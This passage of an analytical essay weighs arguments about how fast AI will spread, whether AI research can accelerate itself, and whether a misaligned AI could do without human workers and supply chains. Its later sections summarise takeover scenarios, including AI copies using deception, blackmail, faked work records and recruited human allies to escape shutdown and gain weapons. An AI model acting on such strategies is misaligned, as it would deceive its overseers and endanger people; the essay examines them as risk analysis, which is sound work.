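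Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behavior or outcomes, such as criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that safety concerns, often backed by regulators, already greatly slow AI adoption where its decisions have serious consequences, and they expect this to continue. Their list is good evidence about software that institutions buy to score people, but it covers very little of what people now do with chatbots.

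### Cowen's case for a slow take-off

Cowen is optimistic about the technology, so his February 2025 case for slow adoption doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. He starts with Baumol's cost disease, which has already left much of American GDP in inefficient sectors that government runs or subsidises. He thinks these sectors will adopt AI late and use it badly. He told one AI developer that sitting in on a university's faculty senate would be enough to convince someone of this.

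His best-known example is medicine. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the supply of new drugs would depend on how fast the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved them. This is partly right, but a company with ten times as many candidates can also choose better ones. Most drugs that enter human trials fail, so better choices would yield more approvals from the same number of trials.

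In a July 2025 article in *The Economist*, Cowen named energy, data, sluggish institutions and "human stupidity" as obstacles besides regulation, and said that these would matter more as AI got stronger (he quoted the article in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025). The *Economist* article also raised the possibility that even a superintelligence would run out of ideas to find.

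Cowen also borrows from the O-ring model to argue that a smarter AI will add little to what a team of people and AI systems can do, because the people will soon be the team's weakest members. In support, he points out that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the benefit of an invention goes to people other than the inventor and so doesn't show up in the inventor's wage. Firms can also remove slow human partners from the process, as Growiec and Prettner expect.

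He notes that electricity took up to forty years to spread. He expects AI to spread faster, but he thinks experts have usually been too impatient about new technologies. American growth has also stayed close to 2% a year through depressions, wars and inventions. He admits that he can't explain why, but he takes this steadiness as a reason to distrust any forecast far from 2%. The warning is sensible, although growth did speed up once, during the Industrial Revolution.

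Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point to annual growth. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), which describes his June 2026 keynote, reports that he still expects growth to rise from about 2% to about 2.5%. After 30 years, that would make incomes about 16% higher than they would otherwise have been. His estimate is close to Jones and Tonetti's slower forecast, but he did not derive it from a growth model. He compares AI to a piece of *Star Trek* technology landing in the backyard, and doubts that growth models can predict how long society will take to absorb it.

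Cowen's last piece of evidence is that market prices in February 2025 did not reflect expectations of a very rapid transformation, although traders knew about AI. If investors expected to be far richer soon, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates should rise. Those prices show what investors expected at the time, so anyone using the argument later has to check current prices. Prices are also a poor guide to a small chance of catastrophe, since nobody could collect on a bet that humanity would end.

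### A prescription without a doctor

Cowen, Narayanan and Kapoor all expect medicine to adopt AI slowly. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering adults in Utah acne prescriptions written by AI. A patient scans their face with a phone and fills in a medical history, and the software scores the acne, chooses among eight creams and gels, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, 2026). The app costs about $5 a month, while a dermatologist visit typically costs $150 to $300.

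The law normally requires a licensed prescriber, but Utah waived that rule for this pilot. The exemption lasts a year and could be renewed for two more. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the exemption to the services in the company's proposal. The company may not suggest that the state endorses its product, and its terms of service may not limit its liability for physical harm.

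Doctors' supervision shrinks in three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out:

| Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | The AI issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
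| After that | A physician checks a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the sampling could begin no earlier than the end of December 2026.

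This does slow adoption. A chatbot can reach millions of people on the day of its release, whereas Nolla must first treat 500 patients in one state under full review. But the state and the company agreed in advance on how to loosen the restrictions, and the conditions are fairly easy to meet. If the treatment seriously harmed one patient in 500, there would still be a 37% chance that none of the first 500 patients would be seriously harmed. If a million people then used the service, about 2,000 of them would be. This hardly matters for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling, but the same schedule would be a weak test of a more dangerous drug.

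The medical profession has slowed adoption somewhat. Earlier in 2026, Utah let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew prescriptions that doctors had already written. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that nobody had consulted it and asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. The state refused on the grounds that a licensed physician still reviewed and signed each renewal and that the software passed 28% of encounters to human clinicians, according to Medical Economics' *Utah's AI prescription pilot survives pushback* (2026). It did drop two drugs from the programme's list. Nolla met the board before launching, and a physician the board chose now oversees the reviews of its prescriptions.

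The consumer group Public Citizen objected to this kind of design in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), saying that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said of the renewals programme that courts have not yet decided whether the company behind an AI system is liable for mistakes in the way that a doctor who signs a prescription is. Hanson's argument that makers will test carefully because they are liable for damage depends on how courts decide this.

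As slow sectors become more expensive, governments have more reason to let AI into them, which complicates Cowen's argument that these sectors will hold AI back. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, gives Utah's reasons for allowing the pilot as a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices, all symptoms of the cost disease. Nolla's chief medical adviser hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control.

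### Many users, shallow use

Surveys of American workplaces fit the forecast of slow adoption fairly well. About a quarter of businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had stopped growing.

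Consumers have adopted AI much faster. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Most chatbot users don't need a training course or approval from a manager or regulator.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating such numbers as a measure of diffusion, because it also matters how long people use AI and what for. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. They also argued that ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users in two months came from curious early adopters, and that a year later it had apparently reached only 200 million. That argument has not held up well, because growth picked up again. OpenAI's 1.2 billion, a figure for the whole company, is six times as many.

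Estimates of how many doctors use AI depend on which uses are counted. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and one of its writers, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, finds the number believable. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider asking for second opinions reasonable, because even an unreliable assistant can catch errors.

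The workplace surveys also can't show why use is shallow. Better AI could suddenly speed up adoption if employees rarely use it because it makes too many mistakes, but it might help much less if the reason is that their employer hasn't reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the second explanation, which is why they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis. Their own example of the "thinking" models falls between the two explanations, since a small change in the product raised use sharply without any firm reorganising its work.

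### AI that installs itself

The AI Futures Project thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users and that the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Its main example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In July 2025 an update led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and post graphic threats for hours. X took it down briefly, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The AI Futures Project also cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year.

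The explanation is that a general AI system needs no special integration. Employees would not have used a criminal-risk formula at work against company policy, but a lawyer can consult a chatbot much as they would a paralegal. This is a good reason to doubt that we can predict how language models will spread from the sepsis tool or the 50 prediction programs. It is less convincing as a claim about the whole economy. A firm that adopts quickly puts pressure on its rivals to do the same if it can take their customers, but a hospital with few competitors can adopt slowly.

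On self-driving cars, the group replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. It argues that the cars took two decades because their AI systems learned poorly from limited experience, and that better systems might need much less time. The comparison favors the group's case, since a teenager starts with 16 years of seeing and moving around, but it does show that the delay came partly from how the AI systems learned and not just from obstacles in the world.

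Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and writer who works with the AI Futures Project, accepts in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that it is hard to get a new technology widely adopted. Computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most jobs, partly because firms needed IT departments, security experts and special software. Alexander argues that a sufficiently capable AI could do that work itself. The day after a company signed a contract, the AI could start connecting itself to the company's systems and draw up a plan to train the staff.

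Alexander estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is close to the definition of powerful AI, to actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this takes less than three years and a 50% chance that it takes less than ten. He also gives a 50% chance that AI will be obviously smarter than the best human geniuses in most fields within four years of the same starting point. He therefore expects superhuman AI to arrive before AI of roughly human ability has finished spreading. These are personal guesses, but the order matters for the safety argument because society could still be adapting to one generation of AI when a far more capable one appears.

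Alexander thinks regulation will slow AI adoption more than anything else, and it accounts for nearly all of the probability he gives to a delay of more than ten years. But he notes that it has delayed the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five years. He expects AI to succeed first in jobs that need no permission, and then to be allowed into others because of that record. Utah is taking a similar approach on a small scale, except that the state grants a narrow permission first and loosens supervision as evidence comes in.

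Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on adoption lie outside AI systems, so a better system can't remove them. They point out that American air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. An AI that installs itself would save a firm from hiring technicians, but it wouldn't give anyone the authority to overrule a regulator or a reluctant board.

Self-installation could also make adoption riskier. An AI that connects itself to a company's systems needs access to accounts and records from the start. Ordinary installations are slower partly because people have to decide which permissions to grant and check that things work. If the AI does this instead, the company gets its software sooner but knows less about what the software can access.

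### Danger before wide use

Narayanan and Kapoor, two of the most prominent believers in slow diffusion, reject the inference from slow adoption to safety, at least for misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they base their forecast for jobs on diffusion and their view of misuse on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They write that an attacker does not need to go through an organisation's slow process of adoption. One criminal with a capable model can do harm while three quarters of American businesses still do not use AI.

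Narayanan and Kapoor's view of misaligned AI rests mainly on a separate claim, that people can keep AI systems under control without first working out how to give them the right goals. Engineers can restrict what a system may access, monitor what it does and build in automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor say that someone could accept their economics and reject this claim, or the reverse. They still see one link between the two, because they think AI causes harm mainly once somebody deploys it.

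Much depends on who deploys AI. The AI Futures Project cares most about adoption by AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. Laboratories use their own latest models early. In a survey the Project cites, 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. These adopters hardly affect counts of businesses using AI, in which a laboratory has the same weight as any other firm. Adoption figures also leave out models that their makers are still testing, however capable those models are.

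Low adoption in some places would still be reassuring. If people kept AI away from the controls of banks, power grids and weapons systems, a misaligned AI would have less to seize. Even Alexander thinks AI probably couldn't become impossible for humans to stop unless it was widely deployed or had abilities far above the human range. He gives a 50% chance that AI reaches that point within ten years of being able to do most knowledge work, and a 25% chance that it takes more than 50 years. An AI that was superhumanly good at persuasion might get there sooner, because it could talk people out of stopping it.

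The number of places where AI may act without a person's approval would be a better measure of danger than the share of firms that use it. Nolla's first 500 patients will not change any national statistic, but a similar change in a bank's payment system, from approving every transaction to checking one in ten, as with Nolla's prescriptions, would matter. It would also help to know what an AI system in each place could do if it failed or turned against its operators. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their benchmarking project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into an early warning system that tracks when AI agents become capable of transforming particular fields. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

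## Whether AI research can speed up without the rest of the economy

The forecasts of slow growth and slow adoption concern the economy as a whole. A handful of companies do AI research, and they depend much more on researchers, computers and electricity than on workers in other sectors, such as nurses or teachers. A few laboratories could therefore make AI far more capable within a year or two while most people's working lives barely changed. In that case, slow growth and adoption in the wider economy would do little to delay the danger.

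Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) calls the automation of AI research "the default story of AI doom", although Reed doubts it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, for example, systems far better than the best humans at all cognitive work arrive only a year after coding is fully automated. Jones and Tonetti's growth model can't settle whether AI research can speed up without the rest of the economy, because it doesn't treat AI research separately from other research.

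### From AI researchers to better models

The AI research feedback loop consists of AI systems doing AI research, which produces better AI systems, which do more of it. Suppose a researcher thinks that a different mix of training text would make models learn faster. Somebody writes the code, trains two small models, one on each mix, and compares them. If the new mix wins, the team tries it on a larger model, and if it still wins, they use it for the next full-sized one. AI systems now do much of this work under human direction. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its busiest internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

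The new model can then help with the research by doing tasks that the old one failed at, or by doing the same tasks with less computing power, so that the laboratory can run more copies on the same chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

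Only part of AI progress can speed up in this way. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), divides the growth of AI's computing resources into three factors. Each year, better chips give about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, spending on chips rises about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance about threefold. Together these give roughly a tenfold gain, or about three and a half doublings. Chips and spending depend on factories and investors outside the laboratory. Algorithms supply about 1.6 of those doublings, so a laboratory that got no more chips would at first progress less than half as fast. The loop would have to speed up work on algorithms enough to make up the difference.

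If AI's contribution to AI research more than offset whatever was slowing that research, growth could become faster than exponential. An exponentially growing quantity doubles at regular intervals. In hyperbolic growth, which Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind discuss, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the equations reach infinity on a particular date. Real systems hit limits long before that and their growth levels off, but the researchers consider it unknown where those limits are for AI research.

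### Weak links inside the laboratory

Computing power is the most obvious limit. An AI system could propose a thousand new mixes of training text in an afternoon, but somebody has to train models to find out which ones work. In a simple model, research needs two inputs, researchers and computing power for experiments, and each accounts for half of the cost. The gain formula for weak links then implies that adding unlimited AI researchers to a fixed set of chips doubles research output if σ is 0.5 and raises it 16-fold if σ is 0.8. The table also shows the effect of making researchers faster by a limited amount.

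| How much faster researchers work | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.1 |
| 12 times | 1.34 | 1.85 | 2.9 |
| 40 times | 1.35 | 1.95 | 4.2 |
| Without limit | 1.35 | 2 | 16 |

The even split of costs is an assumption. If researchers accounted for 30% of the cost instead, unlimited researchers would multiply output by 1.4 at a σ of 0.5 and by about 4 at a σ of 0.8.

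In a laboratory, σ depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. A better researcher may choose more informative experiments, stop the hopeless ones early and learn more from old results. How large the experiments must be also matters. If researchers can learn most of what they need from small models, every improvement in algorithms lets them run more experiments on the same chips. If they learn much only from models close in size to the newest one, they will run fewer useful experiments on the same chips as models grow.

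Attempts to estimate σ from data have not narrowed it down much. The estimates in Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) range from no substitution between inputs to easy substitution, according to Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra chips, and if it is above one, chips are not a bottleneck. Other economists who model AI-driven growth assume values between 0.5 and 0.67, but those come largely from studies of capital and labour in the whole economy. Laboratories have also expanded their staff and computing power together, so their records provide little evidence about a laboratory with a thousand times the researchers and the same chips.

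Even if computing power holds AI research back, it has been growing nearly fourfold a year by Genewein and colleagues' figures, while human work, the main bottleneck in the wider economy, improves slowly. Research that depends on computing power could therefore still go very fast, as long as investors keep paying and chip factories keep delivering. Comparing an AI laboratory with a string quartet exaggerates how much weak links would slow its research.

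Researchers' own work has bottlenecks too. Thomas Kwa of the testing organisation METR has examined the effect of AI speeding up only coding, though his colleagues there disagree with some of his conclusions. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work, and neither can replace the other. If coding becomes instant, they can spend all their time on the other work and do twice as much of it, so the amount of useful code can at most double. If a laboratory produces far more than twice as much code as before, either the other work was less of a bottleneck than it seemed or people are writing code they would not have bothered with when coding took longer.

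Anthropic and its critics have disagreed about how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic's staff reported becoming about four times as productive with Mythos, one of its models, and the company estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times that gain, or about a 40-fold speed-up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was very sceptical of this estimate and guessed that a five-fold speed-up would be enough. The two sides may be assuming different values of σ, since in the table a 40-fold speed-up roughly doubles research output at a σ of 0.5 and a five-fold one does so at 0.8. This comparison is loose because overall progress also depends on how fast computing power grows.

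### Cheaper AI as well as better AI

In an October 2026 paper, Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, applies the economists' model of tasks to AI research. Tadepalli examines whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and a fixed human staff, a scenario that many AI researchers call a software intelligence explosion. In the model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, or in efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of computing power yields on the tasks it can already do. Efficiency gains include doing those tasks better as well as with less computing power.

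If only efficiency improves, AI does an enormous amount of work on some tasks, but the laboratory still has to wait for people to do the rest, which is another example of the cost disease.

Gains in capability alone would not sustain an acceleration, though the reason is less obvious. Take a laboratory with 100 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 900 AI researchers. When AI learns a task that only people could do, the laboratory can use its staff and chips better, but it doesn't gain more of either, so the same 900 AI researchers must cover more tasks. Even if AI learned every task, the laboratory would never have more than 1,000 researchers' worth of work. Since ideas get harder to find, a fixed workforce makes slower and slower progress. But halving the computing power that each AI researcher needs would turn the 900 into 1,800. Tadepalli compares such efficiency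 gains to population growth for AI researchers, and concludes that no acceleration can last without them.

An explosion requires each doubling of cumulative research to more than double both efficiency and the most research the laboratory could do if AI work were unlimited and only the human tasks held it back. Tadepalli checks the efficiency condition by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of laboratory staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold of one.

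To measure capability, the paper uses METR's estimates of the longest task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that AI models complete half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software. The distribution of task lengths in METR's tests implies that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting return is 3.45, well above one. This assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, which seems doubtful for something like choosing a research direction.

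The uncertainty is very large. Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times from ranges covering the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% probability of an explosion. A more robust finding is that efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80% of the draws. Estimates of annual efficiency gains range from 9% to more than threefold. The 9% estimate comes from a study that accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and traced 2,700-fold of it to changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. Those gains may not continue if a laboratory's supply of chips stops growing.

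Another reason to think 1.07 is too high is that computing power grew along with staff during the years Tadepalli measures, and some of the efficiency gains presumably came from running more experiments. Dividing by staff growth alone attributes those gains to researchers. The paper acknowledges this mismatch, and it leaves out computing power for experiments altogether. It is therefore useful for judging whether AI can stand in for human researchers, but much less so for judging whether AI researchers would run out of chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli also leaves out two possibilities that would make an explosion more likely: that AI takes over all of the research, and that it becomes better than any human at deciding what to study.

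### What METR found at Anthropic

Most of the evidence about the loop so far comes from one company. METR examined Anthropic's internal records between 12 August and 29 October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and efficiency, and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times.

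The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The scores are on an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models that were still unreleased.

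METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stresses that this share is uncertain. If the share is right, AI's contribution alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. AI mostly helped human researchers rather than working on its own.

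How much more AI can speed up progress depends on how much it had to raise researchers' productivity to produce the speedup so far. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they were right, and if progress rises in proportion to research output, then σ in the two-input calculation is a little below 0.5, and even unlimited AI researchers would add almost nothing more. If AI made them about three times as productive, σ is about 0.8 and most of the possible speedup is still to come. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

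METR looked for bottlenecks directly, including in computing power for experiments, and saw no evidence of any that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. This counts against the low values of σ. The evaluators add that their view of the bottlenecks changed several times as they learned more, so they are not confident in it. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes more of the finding, and says that a naive extrapolation puts AI that fully improves itself less than a year away. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

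The report is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended this by arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. Infobae reports that METR also said progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, and that an index of easily checked tasks may overstate how much the models have improved.

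*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives Anthropic's own estimate of how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. The company sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time they take, and rated each on a six-level scale designed by the research group Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had reached that level for 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude collaborated with people or led on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it unsupervised.

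The share of tasks that AI leads rose strikingly within six months, even if the levels are rough, though Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. But that share does not measure the speed of research. If the other 74% of tasks include deciding what to try next, and those decisions take as long as ever, laboratories could automate many more tasks before research went much faster. That may well be so, because according to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

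### High scores without general ability

Reed accepts that laboratories may automate AI research but doubts that general superiority would follow quickly. Human or AI researchers in a data centre can improve only what they can score. Reed therefore expects an isolated AI that improves itself against tests to keep getting better at the tests without becoming able to run a large company or cure Alzheimer's. The name for this outcome, "Goodhart singularity", comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

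The argument is that AI systems have become good at the things they could practise. The internet holds an enormous record of people writing code, but only commentary on most other work. Reed compares training on such text to teaching a chess program from chess commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently from each example wouldn't help with kinds of work that have no examples.

One problem with simulated practice is that somebody has to judge whether the AI is improving. Reed cites a well-known test in which AI systems fix problems in real software. The software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. For many goals, such as designing a product that people want, there is no correct answer until customers choose. Reed concludes that AI companies will have to put their systems to work throughout the economy to make them generally superior,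 which would take time and money. If so, the slow adoption that Cowen, Narayanan and Kapoor expect would also slow the improvement of AI systems.

METR's main finding fits this view, since it concerns well-specified tasks. So does the way companies train models now. Engineers spend about a week building each practice environment to fix one observed weakness, which doesn't look like the growth of a single general intelligence. But automated researchers could build those environments too, and far more of them, wherever a computer can check the result. Reed also considers an AI that becomes such a fast learner in the laboratory that it needs little practice outside, but argues that nobody could develop this ability without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This argument is weaker than the rest of the case, because a laboratory can test how fast a model learns unfamiliar games, programming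 languages and branches of mathematics, although success there might not carry over to politics or war.

Reed's argument also offers less reassurance about the abilities that are easiest to score. It is easy to check whether an attack has given the attacker control of a computer, and a laboratory can run millions of attempts on its own machines. Among recent achievements, Genewein and colleagues list an OpenAI project in which AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that could give an ordinary user greater control of a machine. Reed's argument applies more strongly to skills such as persuasion, which need people to practise on. But more than a billion people already talk to chatbots, so AI companies don't have to wait for slow-moving hospitals and factories to provide them.

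## Whether AI systems can do without human workers and supply chains

However fast AI research goes, the systems that come out of it will run, at least at first, on chips that people made and on electricity from power stations that people operate. Smith took this as a reason to think a robot uprising distant. The research group AI Impacts applied the same point to human extinction in the essay *A TAI Which Kills All Humans Might Also Doom Itself*. (TAI is short for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world drastically.)

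The essay responds to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that losing a fight with a very powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a fight, because an AI that killed everyone would also lose the workers and supply chains that keep it running. Power plants have countless parts that break and that people must replace. The chips that run AI last an estimated five to seven years, and new ones come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Its steps are spread across the world, and a few firms control each one. Much of the skill involved exists only in engineers' heads, and other organisations have found it difficult to copy.

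### One chip, from order to replacement

Data centres depend on human workers and a long supply chain to replace failed chips. Miners dig very pure quartz from specialised mines, and another firm turns it into silicon wafers. A factory, quite possibly one of TSMC's in Taiwan, prints circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines like ASML's. Workers ship the finished chip to the data centre and install it. Others keep the building cool and the power on, and in five to seven years the data centre has to order another chip.

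Machines already do much of the routine work in a chip factory, while people deal with what goes wrong, using knowledge that is hard to write down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee said that thousands of people in Taiwan handle very specific tasks, such as choosing the settings a machine needs to avoid a particular fault. He thought that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His opponent, Ajeya Cotra of METR, guessed that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems going. Nobody has counted them, and Cotra would like somebody to map the whole supply chain.

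Power would run out long before chips did, because an electricity grid could collapse within days without operators. Some AI safety researchers think an AI could get round this with a couple of robots, some solar panels and a few car batteries. It could scavenge chips from homes and abandoned data centres, and might eventually make its own with slower but much simpler methods than ASML's. This seems possible in principle, but the robots would have to be good at repairs from the first day, and the AI would go from filling data centres to running on solar power from a few rooftops.

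### Four conditions

Dependence on people restrains an AI system only if all of these are true:

- The system's goals reach years into the future, so that its own survival matters to them.
- It understands how much it depends on people.
- It has no machines that can do people's work.
- It can't get people to go on working after it takes control.

AI Impacts itself doubts that an AI would necessarily have long-term goals. The essay answers that an AI without them would also have less reason to seize power and resources. That is a fair answer for a system with no ambitions, but a weaker one for a system that expects to be replaced soon. AI companies replace their models often. If a misaligned system expected a successor with different goals within months, waiting would gain it little, and the prospect of a power cut would deter it less.

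An AI capable of taking over the world would surely know that power stations need staff. The greater worry is that it might wrongly believe it could manage without people. AI Impacts argues that an AI would have to test its skills first or risk its whole future on untested ones, and that people would notice the tests. It is much easier to see that an AI is making its own chips or running its own grid than to find out whether it is lying about its goals.

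But an AI could run these tests openly. Cotra expects companies to train AI systems on what the Taiwanese specialists know, because AI developers already want more chips than TSMC can make. An AI could then find out whether it can run a chip factory by running one at the owner's request. Lee was less sure that firms would gain much by replacing the staff of an existing factory, though he agreed that building more factories would be profitable.

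### Keeping people at work

An AI that took control wouldn't need to replace human workers if it could employ them. In a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described how this might happen without any AI cleverer than a person. He assumed an AI that could do anything a remote worker can and that cost far more to develop than to run. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, he calculated that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year, a number equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

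People could switch off the servers, so the AI copies would need property where they were safe from shutdown. Karnofsky suggests that they could use deception, blackmail or promises of good treatment later to recruit human allies, who could rent servers and buildings in their own names. The copies could also fake the records on a company's machines to appear to be doing their jobs, and mostly behave well until they were strong enough to win. They would use money from trading or inventions to pay for more servers, then robots and weapons.

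Karnofsky assumes that the copies cooperate with one another, though systems from rival companies might not. But nothing in the scenario cuts AI off from its supply chain. Miners and grid engineers keep working because somebody pays them, and few would ask who the final customer was.

AI Impacts argues that enslaving or persuading everyone with the skills an AI needs would be much harder than winning over a small, chosen group, since the workers live all over the world and disagree about politics. That is true if the AI has to win them over, but it matters less if they only have to keep working, which conquerors have often achieved by force. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), gives the example of the Netherlands, a country of nine million that surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or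 one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country.

The Observatory was replying to Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025) describes his team's attempt to work out how AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or powerful greenhouse gases. They found that this would be immensely difficult, though not impossible. Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer also concluded that the AI would have to be able to keep operating without human support, because it would need to take further steps after society began to collapse.

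AI's dependence on human workers and supply chains is a good reason to doubt that it could cause extinction in one sudden attack. The Observatory responds that an AI could take control first, keep people working for as long as it needed them, and do as it liked afterwards.

Cotra and Lee discussed how few people an AI would need. Cotra described workers without special training who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do. Lee agreed that such a society might be possible a decade or more before robots could replace people altogether, though he hoped nobody would put up with it. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might need only thousands of people to help them, but Lee thought the number would be far higher because the leftover jobs are scattered around the world. Someone would have to be on site, for example, at a Chilean mine that produces a metal the AI needs.

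For safety, the number of people AI still needs matters more than the date when that number reaches zero. A strike or mass refusal could stop an AI that depends on tens of millions of people, but one that needs a few hundred only has to find that many who will work for money, out of fear or because they agree with it.

### What robots can do now

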